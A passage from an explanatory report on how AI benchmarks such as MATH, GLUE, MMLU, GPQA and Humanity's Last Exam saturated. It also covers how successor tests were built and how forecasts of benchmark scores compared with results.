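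The most specific prediction was for MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) extrapolated from the slow gains of larger models and calculated that a score of 40% would take about 10³⁵ parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That is nearly 10²⁴ times the 175 billion in GPT-3, the largest model they tested. They concluded that larger versions of the same models would not solve MATH "in the foreseeable future" and that researchers would probably need new algorithms.

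By early 2026 the top five models were within one point of each other, and close to a perfect score, on MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH. This is consistent with the makers' claim that an increase in size alone would not be enough, because later models also used new methods, such as o1's training in step-by-step reasoning. In 2021, making a model write out its steps before answering had lowered its accuracy on MATH. An extrapolation that assumes methods stay the same can be correct and still be of little use in predicting how long a test will last.

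### How firm the human-level dates are

For GLUE and SuperGLUE, the date when models passed humans depends on a single task in each.

GLUE had no overall human score until Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured one a year after its release. They used non-experts, who learned each task from brief instructions and 20 examples. On 24 May 2019 the humans led the top model by 87.1 to 83.9, but by early July a model led by 1.3 points. In the months before, researchers had found a way to generate extra training data for one of the nine tasks, working out what a pronoun refers to. Scores on its test of only 146 examples rose from 65.1%, which a model could get by always giving the same answer, to 90.4%. That improvement alone adds 2.8 points to the nine-task average, more than twice the model's lead, so without it the top model would probably still have been behind.

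On SuperGLUE, DeBERTa scored 89.9 against a human score of 89.8 on 29 December 2020, and a combination of several DeBERTa models reached 90.3 a week later. The AI Index (2021), an annual report on the field, points out that a higher average doesn't mean a model was better at every task. Humans still scored higher than the combined model on five of the eight. The combined model led overall because it was nine points ahead on MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, without which humans would have led by 93.1 to 92.3.

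The human score was also imprecise. According to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), part of it came from majority votes by five crowdworkers on 100 test examples per task. At 90% accuracy, a score on 100 examples has a standard error of 3 points. If all eight tasks had used 100 examples, the average would have had a standard error of about 1 point, ten times DeBERTa's first lead.

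*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021) recalculates the SuperGLUE scores with the geometric mean, which a low score on any one task lowers more than it lowers the ordinary average. This puts humans back ahead of DeBERTa, by 88.7 to 87.6, but only because the calculation includes two diagnostic tests that don't count towards the official score. On the eight official tasks, DeBERTa still has the higher geometric mean, by 89.9 to 89.1.

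The date when models passed humans on MMLU depends on which humans they are compared with. Crowdworkers scored 34.5%, and GPT-3 had already scored 43.9% when the test came out. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 89.8%. They used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile where an exam published one, such as 87% for the US medical licensing exams, and made an educated guess for the rest. For MATH, they gave 20 problems to six university students. One who disliked mathematics solved 8, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18.

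### What the two best-known studies measured

The idea that benchmarks saturate ever faster comes largely from a chart in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021). It covers six popular benchmarks: MNIST, ImageNet, GLUE, the speech-recognition test Switchboard, and two versions of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. Each benchmark's line starts at −1, the first recorded score, and crosses 0 when models reach human performance. Kiela and colleagues conclude that reaching human performance used to take decades and now takes a few years.

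Kiela and colleagues' "decades" can apply only to MNIST and Switchboard, which date from the 1990s. ImageNet was 12 years old when their paper came out. They also write that GLUE saturated within a year, but after 13 months the best model was still three points below the human score. These are small exaggerations, and the older tests clearly did take longer to saturate.

A bigger problem is that the three oldest benchmarks test images or speech and the three newest test language, so the chart can't show whether saturation sped up over time or differs between fields. Dynabench is a platform where people keep writing new examples to fool the latest models. Meta AI said in its announcement that the project started with language because rapid saturation was worst there. The chart was a good argument for the platform, but it is weak evidence about benchmarks in general.

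Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, covered far more ground. They gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in vision and language from Papers With Code, a website that collected published scores. They did not time how long models took to reach human level, since most benchmarks have no human score. Instead they sorted benchmarks by how the record score had changed over time. Only 654 benchmarks had enough data, meaning at least five records over at least a year. Some used several metrics, so there were 1,079 curves in all:

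- 460 curves (43%) rose steadily.
- 378 (35%) rose early and then levelled off.
- 241 (22%) stayed nearly flat and then jumped.

Even among well-used benchmarks, early levelling-off was not the most common pattern. A curve can also level off before a test is solved. Ott and colleagues list three possible causes: models have reached the ceiling, methods have stopped improving, or researchers have lost interest. Their measure of progress doesn't distinguish between these, because it expresses each gain as a share of the distance between a benchmark's first and best results. A test that researchers abandoned at 60% accuracy can therefore look as complete as one on which models reached 99%.

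Researchers very often lost interest in benchmarks. About half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from fewer than three points in time, though some may have been used more than Papers With Code recorded. Ott and colleagues estimated that the website had captured about a third of all record-setting results, but only 14 of the 365 papers they sampled reported such results, so the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to 60%.

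BIG-Bench is a prominent example of a test that fell out of use. Esposito and Zhang say its makers were responding to the quick fall of SuperGLUE, and Ott and colleagues hoped its breadth would make it last longer. Akhtar and colleagues also name it as an example of a durable design, but they had to leave it out of their own study of saturation because it had no up-to-date ranking. They did include BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of its more difficult tasks, and classed it as unsaturated. Those tasks may still be hard, or developers may have stopped reporting their newest models' scores on them.

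### Whether benchmarks wear out faster each time

A list of beaten benchmarks can make it seem that models are beating them faster even when they aren't. Suppose that benchmarks have always lasted between 1 and 15 years, with every lifespan in that range equally likely, and that in 2021 someone lists all those that models have beaten. The listed benchmarks from 1998 would have lasted eight years on average, and those from 2018 only two, because any 2018 benchmark that will last more than three years is still unbeaten and so isn't on the list. Relying on famous examples adds to this bias, since people are more likely to remember a test that models beat surprisingly fast.

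How long a benchmark lasts also depends on how well models score at the start. El Filali and Bedar cite advice from Ofir Press, who created the programming benchmark SWE-bench, that the best models should score between 0.1% and 10% on a new test. If they score 80%, he considers the test dead. Models started at 70.0 on GLUE and 71.5 on SuperGLUE, only 17 and 18 points below humans. MMLU started 41 points below its expert estimate, and MATH started lower still, so it is not surprising that they lasted longer.

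GLUE and SuperGLUE are the best pair to compare directly because they started with nearly the same gap between models and humans. Models took about 14 months to pass humans on GLUE and about 20 months on SuperGLUE. The later test lasted longer, but two tests can't establish a trend, and the dates are as uncertain as the human scores they depend on.

How long GPQA lasted depends on the measure used. OpenAI's o1-preview passed the company's PhDs ten months after the test came out, faster than models had passed humans on GLUE. Reaching a score that left little room for doubt took 20 months, the same as SuperGLUE. But GPQA continued to separate the best models for about two years, and Epoch AI credits it with "remarkable staying power", whereas GLUE and SuperGLUE stopped being useful at about the time models reached human level.

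Akhtar and colleagues found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were already saturated, which may be the best evidence that newer tests wear out faster. If those benchmarks were one year old on average, and benchmarks of every age wore out at the same rate, about 94% should be saturated after five years. Among benchmarks more than five years old, only 54.5% were. The gap could instead come from saturated old tests that are missing from the sample.

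The lifespan of well-known benchmarks seems to have fallen in one large drop rather than declining steadily. ImageNet was useful for more than a decade, and Ott and colleagues found that models were still setting new image classification records well into 2021. The major language and science tests released from 2018 to 2023 lasted one to four years, and the later ones did not wear out sooner. GLUE lasted about 15 months, SuperGLUE about 20 months, MMLU nearly four years and GPQA about two years.

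## How the successors to GPQA were built and how long they have lasted

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the best-known successor to GPQA, came out in January 2025, when the best models scored about 8%. By the end of 2026 the record was 55% for models working alone and 74% for models with tools such as web search. By then Artificial Analysis had replaced the exam in its index with a shorter, cleaner version, on which the top score was initially 68%.

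### From open call to finished exam

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training AI, made the exam. GPQA hired its question writers, but these organisations held an open call with $500,000 in prizes. That comes to $200 for each question in the final exam, roughly GPQA's budget per question. Most of the accepted questions won no prize, and their writers only got their names on the paper.

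Contributors came from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, each had to submit a question, a short answer that others could easily verify, a worked solution, and their name and affiliation. The makers accepted questions based on unpublished research but banned open-ended questions, matters of interpretation, and anything related to weapons of mass destruction. In the final exam, 76% of the questions ask for an exact answer, such as a number or a name, and the rest are multiple choice with five or more options. About 14% of all questions include an image.

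Next, the questions went through an adversarial filter. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 tried every question, and two smaller or earlier versions of o1 also tried those without images. An exact-answer question went forward only if every model failed, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model answered correctly, since that might have been a lucky guess. When a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, the makers encouraged the contributor to revise the question, for example by changing the number of options.

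About 13,000 questions passed the filter and went to reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help its writer improve it. That left about 6,000 candidates. Organisers and expert reviewers then chose the final questions and kept some back as a private set. Another private set came later, from thousands of questions that people submitted after the release.

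The exam first had 2,700 public questions. Phan and colleagues paid people to report errors until 21 March 2025 and also looked for questions that a web search could answer. If a model with search answered a question that it had missed without search, someone checked the question by hand and removed it if the answer was easy to find. Phan and colleagues replaced some of the deleted questions with others from a reserve and finalized the exam at 2,500 questions on 3 April 2025.

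HLE's safeguard against searchable questions is weaker than GPQA's, in which three skilled people searched the web for each answer. HLE used search models from OpenAI and Perplexity instead, and any answer those models failed to find counted as unsearchable. Search agents have improved a lot since early 2025, so some questions that were hard to look up then may be easy now.

### Why the scores started near zero

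An adversarial filter produces low starting scores even when the models are good. Suppose contributors write 100 questions. A model always gets 50 of them right, always gets 30 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 20. It would score 60% on the full set. The filter removes the questions the model answers correctly, which are the first 50 and, on average, 10 of the last 20. If the model is then tested on the remaining 40, it gets about 5 right, or 12.5%.

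The real filter also had a large effect, blocking more than 80% of all attempts to submit a question, though some of those attempts were repeats. Without it, models would have started with much higher scores on an exam from the same contributors.

The filter pushed models' scores below chance on some questions. A program that guessed at random on every multiple-choice question and left the others blank could score up to 4.8% on the exam. At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6%. The makers therefore warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

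The filter could also make later progress look faster than it was. In the example, a second model might also know 60% of the original questions. If its knowledge were unrelated to the first model's, it would score 60% on the filtered exam. Comparing that with 12.5% would suggest a huge advance, even though both models knew the same share of the original questions.

The scores of two models that weren't used in the filter suggest that this effect was small. DeepSeek R1 scored 8.5% on the text-only questions, and Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic released after the exam, scored 7.8% on all of them. Both scores are about the same as the 8.0% of o1, which was used in the filter. If the filter had mostly selected questions that only its own models found hard, these two should have done much better than o1. So the questions were hard for that whole generation of models, though some were hard only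 because the answer key was wrong.

The first few points of the rise therefore mean very little, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's 21.6% in the first half of 2025 is too big a jump to dismiss for the same reason. However, the questions were public by then, and the makers list later models separately because developers could have trained on them.

### The climb, with and without tools

People often confuse two kinds of HLE score. The official ranking tests models without tools, but developers also report scores for models that can search the web or run code. Zoom complains in *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* that the official ranking excludes tool use, and that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all give the wrong answer when asked for the record score.

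| Date | Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | |
| First half of 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 25.3% | |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | | 74.2% |
| December 2026 | Leader of the official ranking | 54.8% | |

The last with-tools figure in the table comes from Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Good Judgment Open's *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026) adds a score from the long gap between GPT-5 and the end of 2026. On 2 February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro led the Center for AI Safety's own dashboard with 38.3%, which fits the trend without tools.

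Without tools, the best score rose by 47 points in a little under two years. The scores of 8% and 74% are not directly comparable, because tools account for an unknown part of the difference. Web search helps with obscure facts and sometimes turns up the exam's answers.

The room left for improvement depends on how many of the questions are flawed. If 15% are, as the makers' audit suggests, the ceiling is about 85%, and a score of 74.2% is about 11 points below it. If 26% are, as the Qwen team's revisions imply, the ceiling is about 74%, and the model may already have reached it.

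When models take the exam without tools, it can still separate the best one from the rest. In Phan and colleagues' ranking, the leader is 8 points ahead of the second model, and each score has a margin of error of about 2 points. The models in second to sixth place are within 2.2 points of one another, so their order means little. Under Akhtar and colleagues' formula, the gap between first and fifth gives a moderate saturation index of 0.34. In their data, from about a year earlier, the exam's index was 0.22.

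The makers also ask each model how confident it is in each answer, and compare that with how often it is right. At launch, GPT-4o's typical error on this measure was 89 percentage points, because it reported high confidence in answers that were nearly always wrong. The current leader's error is 39 points and the second model's is 20, so the leader's stated confidence is a much worse guide to whether its answers are right. Models could still improve on this measure even if accuracy levels off.

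### How one index replaced GPQA and HLE

Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GPQA Diamond from its Intelligence Index on 4 September 2026, 34 months after the questions came out. It called the test "an exceptional scientific reasoning evaluation that has now been saturated." The company had been planning a larger revision and had delayed changes to keep scores comparable during a run of major releases, but it decided that models were improving too fast to wait.

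Artificial Analysis made the larger revision to its index on 27 October, when it replaced HLE with HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 refined questions from the same makers. The original exam had lasted 21 months. Unlike GPQA, it was dropped while the best models working alone still missed almost half the questions.

Half of HLE-Diamond's questions test reasoning and half test knowledge. The leading models do much better on reasoning:

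| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 58% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 78% | 50% | 64% |

Claude Opus 5.5's whole lead comes from knowledge. Artificial Analysis runs the test without tools, so a model can't look up an obscure fact it never learned, but it can work through a reasoning problem using the information in the question. This suggests that scores would rise considerably if models had web access. It also means that much of the remaining improvement on HLE-Diamond would come from memorising more rare facts, which matters less to a scientist who has a search engine.

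The index also includes CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions. Its makers revised it as CritPt v2, which has 70 questions. Seven leading models tested by Artificial Analysis solved 30 of them in all five attempts, so the index uses only the other 40. GPT-6 Astra scored highest on these with 72%, ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol with 69% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 61%. Models can run code but have no internet access.

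Dropping the 30 questions makes the test look harder, although the remaining questions are unchanged. If GPT-6 Astra solves all 30, as the seven models did, its score on the full 70 would be 84%. For models that strong, the change only lowers scores and widens the gaps between them, so an 11-point lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on the 40 questions would be about 6 points on the 70. For weaker models, it discards information, because some of them would have failed questions that all seven leaders solved.

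This filter is milder than HLE's. Artificial Analysis removed questions that every leading model could reliably answer, whereas HLE removed nearly every question that any of its tested models could answer even once. The milder filter doesn't put the tested models at a disadvantage against later models that are no better, and it favours questions with wrong answer keys much less.

HLE-Diamond and the set of 40 physics questions both had a new leader within three weeks. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first on both and OpenAI second. The records are therefore now above October's 68% and 72%.

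Replacing tests has become routine. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which sets out the company's methods, lists nine tests in the current index and 14 retired ones. At least four of the retired tests have newer versions: HLE, CritPt and the programming tests FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench. These tests keep their names much longer than their questions, so a score means little without the version number.

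### An exam that keeps changing

When Humanity's Last Exam came out, Phan and colleagues called it "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind." The *Nature* article a year later omits that phrase and mostly shortens the exam's name to HLE. It instead announces a successor, HLE-Rolling, which the makers planned to keep correcting and extending so that researchers could move to it once models reached the noise ceiling of the original.

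The exact start date of HLE-Rolling is unclear. The notice from Phan and colleagues is dated 17 September 2026, but that is the date of one version. According to the notice, the makers had been cleaning up the questions for a year, which would put the start around September 2025. Yet the *Nature* article, which the journal accepted in November 2025, describes HLE-Rolling as a plan. Most likely, the work began in 2025 and people outside the project could use the result only later.

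The September version includes corrections from outside experts and replaces some easy questions with harder ones from the private set. Correcting a wrong answer key raises the scores of models that had the right answer, while replacing easy questions lowers all models' scores. These effects can cancel out, so a model could score the same on both versions even if each change had a large effect.

The makers kept some questions private to check whether models do better on the public exam than on unseen questions of the same kind, which would suggest that developers had trained on the public questions. Moving questions out of the private set leaves fewer for this check. The official ranking doesn't include scores on the private questions, so readers can't make the comparison themselves.

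### Size, updates, secrecy and difficulty

In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that developers have a clear but expensive way to raise scores, while nobody has an equally clear way to make a meaningful test of the best models. The successors to GPQA take several approaches to this problem, each with a drawback.

A larger test gives more precise scores. At a score of 50%, the margin of error is about 7 points on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and about 2 points on HLE's 2,500. But adding questions of the same difficulty doesn't postpone saturation, since models reach 95% on the large test at the same time as on the small one. The larger test mainly helps by keeping small differences between high scores visible for longer.

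Large tests are also hard to check, as HLE's many errors show, and expensive to run. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model produced 275 million tokens (word fragments) on the index's nine tests. At the list price of $40 per million, the output alone would cost $11,000.

Recent revisions have instead made the tests smaller, cutting HLE from 2,500 questions to 1,000 and CritPt from 70 to 40 in v2. For HLE, this seems worthwhile if the smaller set has fewer errors, because 1,000 questions still give a margin of error of about 3 points. But if CritPt v2's 40 questions are treated as a sample of research-level physics, a score of 72% has a margin of error of up to 14 points, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 could easily be luck. Comparing the two models question by question would give a firmer answer.

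Regular updates can correct errors and keep a test difficult, but they make it harder to track progress over time. Test makers can reduce this problem by running the same models on the old and new versions. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge, it removed questions that models had saturated, added new ones and reworded ambiguous ones. Scores fell by 2 points on average, and the typical change was only 0.6, so results from the two versions are roughly comparable. For HLE-Rolling, a table of the same models' old and new scores would be more useful than a promise of easy migration.

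Private questions are the most direct protection against training on the test. Artificial Analysis raised their share of its index from 20% to 40% and then to 60% in less than two months. But outsiders can't check the answers to private questions. FutureHouse could check HLE's chemistry and biology answers only because they were public, and a private test with as many errors might go uncorrected for years. The questions also aren't fully private, because the tester usually has to send them to the developer's servers to get the model's answers.

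Some test makers compromise by publishing only part of a test. The first version of CritPt made the questions public but withheld the solutions, so only its makers could mark the answers. For AA-Omniscience, the company publishes a small set of questions, adjusted to give about the same results as the private ones, so outsiders can judge the quality of the questions without having the whole test. HLE-Diamond has no such protection, since it is public and comes from an exam that had already been online for more than a year.

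A benchmark also lasts longer if the best models start out scoring below 10%, as Ofir Press recommends. If scores follow the S-curve that fits GPQA Diamond and models improve at the pace Ho and colleagues estimated, scores take about 2.4 years to rise from 39% to 90%, and about 4 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Each further tenfold cut in the starting score adds about two years.

A test on which every model scores about 1% can't show which is better, so those extra years are of limited use. A low starting score also adds little to a test's life if it comes from a filter or wrong answer keys rather than from real difficulty. HLE started at 8%, and the same curve would put it at about 40% by the end of 2026, but the actual score was 55%. The filter may explain part of the difference, but models may also have improved faster than estimated, or HLE's questions may be more alike in difficulty than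 GPQA's.

By the same reasoning, HLE-Diamond will not last long. Press's rule would have excluded it from the start. Its top score was 68% when it entered the index, and the curve implies that it will reach 90% about 16 months after that.

### Giving up part of the recipe

Epoch AI declared the usual approach to reasoning benchmarks obsolete in May 2026. It suggested giving up at least one of the approach's four features: text-only questions, tasks that take a few hours at most, easy grading, and human experts who outperform the models.

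Adding images takes the least work. The Epoch AI team laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the assembly manual and asked in which step each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%, while people seem to manage the task in well under half an hour. One person can make a test like this in about a week. But images alone don't keep models from catching up. Most questions in the Virology Capabilities Test include an image, and o3 was beating virologists on it in 2025. Images help when the hard part is visual perception, and Epoch AI notes that models are improving quickly at that too.

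Longer tasks could be games, such as a series of *Magic: The Gathering* matches in which a player has to learn from one match to the next, or large software projects, such as writing a compiler as good as the commonly used ones. Just giving models more text to keep track of may not work for much longer. On one test of that kind, Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%. Long tasks also take longer to run. Claude Fable 5.2 already takes 44 minutes on an average task in Artificial Analysis' index, so test makers will have to include fewer tasks, which will make scores less precise.

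Giving up easy grading would bring tests closer to real work, where few results are simply right or wrong. Epoch AI suggests using judges who already assess such work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same rules as the students'. Developers could likewise submit a model's paper to a conference or its story to a competition. But reviewers of papers or stories agree with one another much less than the mathematics judges, who had decades of practice at marking consistently. Human judges are also too slow and expensive to test every new model.

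The last option is to set tasks that no expert can do. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems contains questions that mathematicians have tried and failed to answer, but whose solutions a program can check. Other tests measure how much models can improve something, such as the speed of a numerical program, with no maximum score. These tests can stay useful after models pass any expert baseline, but they can't show how far a model is ahead of experts in percentage points. A solved problem is better evidence of ability than a high exam score, and each one needs to be studied separately.

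The replacements for GPQA have followed this advice only in part. HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis adopted more than five months later, still has short questions that a program can mark. But in the science part of the index, physics questions count for less than Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of longer research tasks.

A different approach is to ask easy questions and require models to answer them reliably. *Humanity's First Exam*, a 2026 paper from Google by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, collects 544 simple prompts in groups of four related ones. In a typical prompt, the model sees a picture and must count the coffee mugs at the front that have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right, so by the usual measure the test was already saturated when it came out. When models had to get all four prompts in a group right, the average for those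 five fell to 85.8%, and one of the weaker models scored 18.6%.

The stricter rule separates models with similar ordinary scores, but the lower scores don't necessarily reveal a new weakness. A model that gets each prompt right 97% of the time, with random mistakes, will get four in a row right about 89% of the time. Occasional random mistakes would therefore produce most of the fall to 85.8%.

The same rule would have less effect on GPQA Diamond. If the 3.7% of questions that GPT-6 Astra misses were random slips, requiring four correct attempts at each question would lower its score from 96.3% to about 86%. If the misses come from wrong answer keys, the model will miss the same questions every time, and its score won't change.

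## How the forecasts were made and how they fared

Most forecasts of AI test scores since 2021 have been too low, sometimes by tens of percentage points. Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that models would soon master GPQA was one of the better ones, but he worded it so loosely that whether it came true depends on how one reads it.

### What Aschenbrenner predicted for GPQA

In Situational Awareness (June 2024), Aschenbrenner put Claude 3 Opus at about 60% on GPQA and PhDs in the right field at about 80%. He expected the benchmark "to fall as well, in the next generation or two." His expert figure set a high bar for models. It is close to the 81.3% that GPQA's original checkers scored on the Diamond set, and about ten points above the score of the PhDs OpenAI tested a few months later.

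Aschenbrenner argued by counting orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, a year. Better algorithms reduced the computing power needed for a given result at about the same rate. The two effects multiply, so "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. For the four years after GPT-4, his best guess was a 100,000-fold increase, within a range from 1,000-fold to a million-fold. Tenfold growth for four years gives only 10,000-fold, so he also assumed that spending on the largest computers would grow faster.

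He called the third source of progress "unhobbling", which means removing obvious handicaps, such as having to answer a hard question without working through it first. He estimated that letting models reason step by step helped more on mathematics problems than a tenfold increase in compute would. Further training after GPT-4's release had already raised its GPQA score from about 40% to about 50%. He thought a model able to reason usefully for millions of words instead of hundreds might improve by as much as GPT-4 had over GPT-3. A little reinforcement learning, or training by reward, might be enough, he thought, to teach a model to reason at that length.

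That is close to how OpenAI's o1 raised GPQA scores three months later. But Aschenbrenner never converted effective compute into a GPQA score. He based his GPQA forecast mainly on earlier tests such as MATH, where the best score went from about 5% to 50% in a year and then passed 90%. He also said he could be wrong, because developers were running out of text to train on and progress might stall.

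To score the forecast, one has to decide what counts as a generation and what counts as falling. A generation could be a whole-number step, such as GPT-4 to GPT-5, or any major new model. GPQA could fall when models pass the experts or when they reach its ceiling, which is about 96.5% on the Diamond set. For OpenAI's models, the four combinations come out like this:

| Meaning of "generation" | Models pass 80% | Models reach the ceiling |
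|---|---|---|
| Whole-number steps after GPT-4 | GPT-5, August 2025 (one generation) | GPT-6 Astra, by October 2026 (two generations) |
| Major models after GPT-4o | o3, April 2025 (two generations) | Missed, since o3 scored only 84.1% |

The forecast succeeds in three of the four cases. It does a little worse with Anthropic's numbering, because two whole-number steps from Claude 3 Opus lead to Claude Fable 5, which scored 93.2%, about three points below the ceiling. Aschenbrenner most likely meant that AI would pass the experts, since he wrote beneath some sample questions that it would probably reach the level of expert PhDs soon. On that reading, he was right within eight months. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a running log of AI results, lists a February 2025 score of 84.6% for xAI's Grok 3 using reasoning and extra computation.

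Still, the forecast was hard to prove wrong, because Aschenbrenner gave no date or probability and developers decide how long a generation lasts. He also thought success would mean little. In a footnote, he predicted that every benchmark of the day would saturate, and said this mostly reflected how difficult it is to write hard enough tests.

He was right about GPQA, but in the same essay he predicted that freely downloadable models would fall well behind. Edison (2026), in *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, marks that prediction as wrong because the best of these models were only three to six months behind.

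### Forecasts for MATH and MMLU

The Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt had asked for dates and probabilities three years earlier. In August 2021, his research group opened a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted the best scores on four benchmarks for the end of June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes per question. Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported the first results:

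| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video clips) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead a model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The contestants had not expected MATH scores above 50% until 2025. Google's model Minerva passed 50% in 2022, and the result came out on the day the question closed. The forecast would have looked far better if the result had come out a day later.

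Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU. The limit can't explain the miss on MATH, because Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, also guessed too low without it. Steinhardt had paid the group about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026, and it gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be higher than the one Minerva reached in 2022.

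Forecasters underestimated some kinds of progress but overestimated how quickly models would improve at resisting misleading images. According to Open Philanthropy, an earlier analysis of 64 AI questions, from July 2021, found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, expected faster progress than occurred.

In the second year, Hypermind's forecasters underestimated MMLU scores again. Their median forecast for June 2023 was 72.5%, but GPT-4 scored 86.4%. Metaculus came closer, with a median of 83%, according to a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. Steinhardt made his own predictions this time, and in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) he placed the MATH result at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th. Both forecasts were good, but two results can't establish much of a track record.

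Another tournament from 2022 shows how much recent news matters. It included superforecasters, who have excellent records on questions about world events but are mostly not AI specialists. In the first round, they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. By June 2024 the best score was over 90%. The AI experts' first-round forecasts were not as low, but Steinhardt suggests that they may simply have heard about Minerva before the round closed. Their median in the final round was 80%.

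### The record for 2025 and 2026

By 2025, some forecasters were doing well. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, had asked readers around the start of the year to predict scores for the end of it, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
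| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |

RE-Bench scores can exceed 1 because 1 is the score of a strong human solution. The forecasters were nearly exact on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. Most of them worked or studied in AI, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were therefore much more inclined to predict rapid progress than the public or most experts.

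But forecasters who expected rapid progress could also be wrong. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, registered her predictions in December 2024 and later wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been too high on almost every benchmark. FrontierMath was the exception, because a week after she registered her predictions, OpenAI announced that o3 had raised the record from about 2% to about 24%.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and judged them more harshly. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By Todd's rule of thumb, what they promised within six months took six to 18 months.

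Much of Todd's evidence comes from LEAP, a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute that includes all of these groups except company leaders. Todd joined in August 2025 and predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, a higher forecast than most of the panel's. Models scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was also above average at 23% for the end of 2026, but models had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

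The FrontierMath comparison needs a correction because Epoch AI repaired or removed 42% of the problems in June 2026. The forecasts were about the old version, on which a model could not have scored 94% by solving the problems correctly. If a third of the old problems had fatal errors, the forecast of 32% on that version would be equivalent to about 48% on a version without them. With that adjustment, the forecast is closer to the 94% score but still far too low.

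Todd gives two reasons for these misses. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts were about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, Todd misjudged how scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, but people easily assume that a model gaining two points this year will gain two points next year.

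Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. When Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) came out, Phan and colleagues called it "plausible" that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. The record without tools was 38.3% in February 2026 and probably passed 50% in the second half of that year.

The forecast may have been almost exactly right for models that use tools. OpenAI's deep research, an agent that searches the web, scored 26.6% in February 2025, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% in November 2026. If scores rose along a smooth S-shaped curve between those dates, they would have crossed 50% around December 2025. But the comparison without tools is fairer, because the exam's official ranking doesn't allow them.

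*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over its own development, also overestimated the pace of progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, with more data, they had raised that estimate to about 75%. Todd cites a range of 70% to 90% and counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, because most of the others underestimated progress by a larger margin.

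### How the sceptics did

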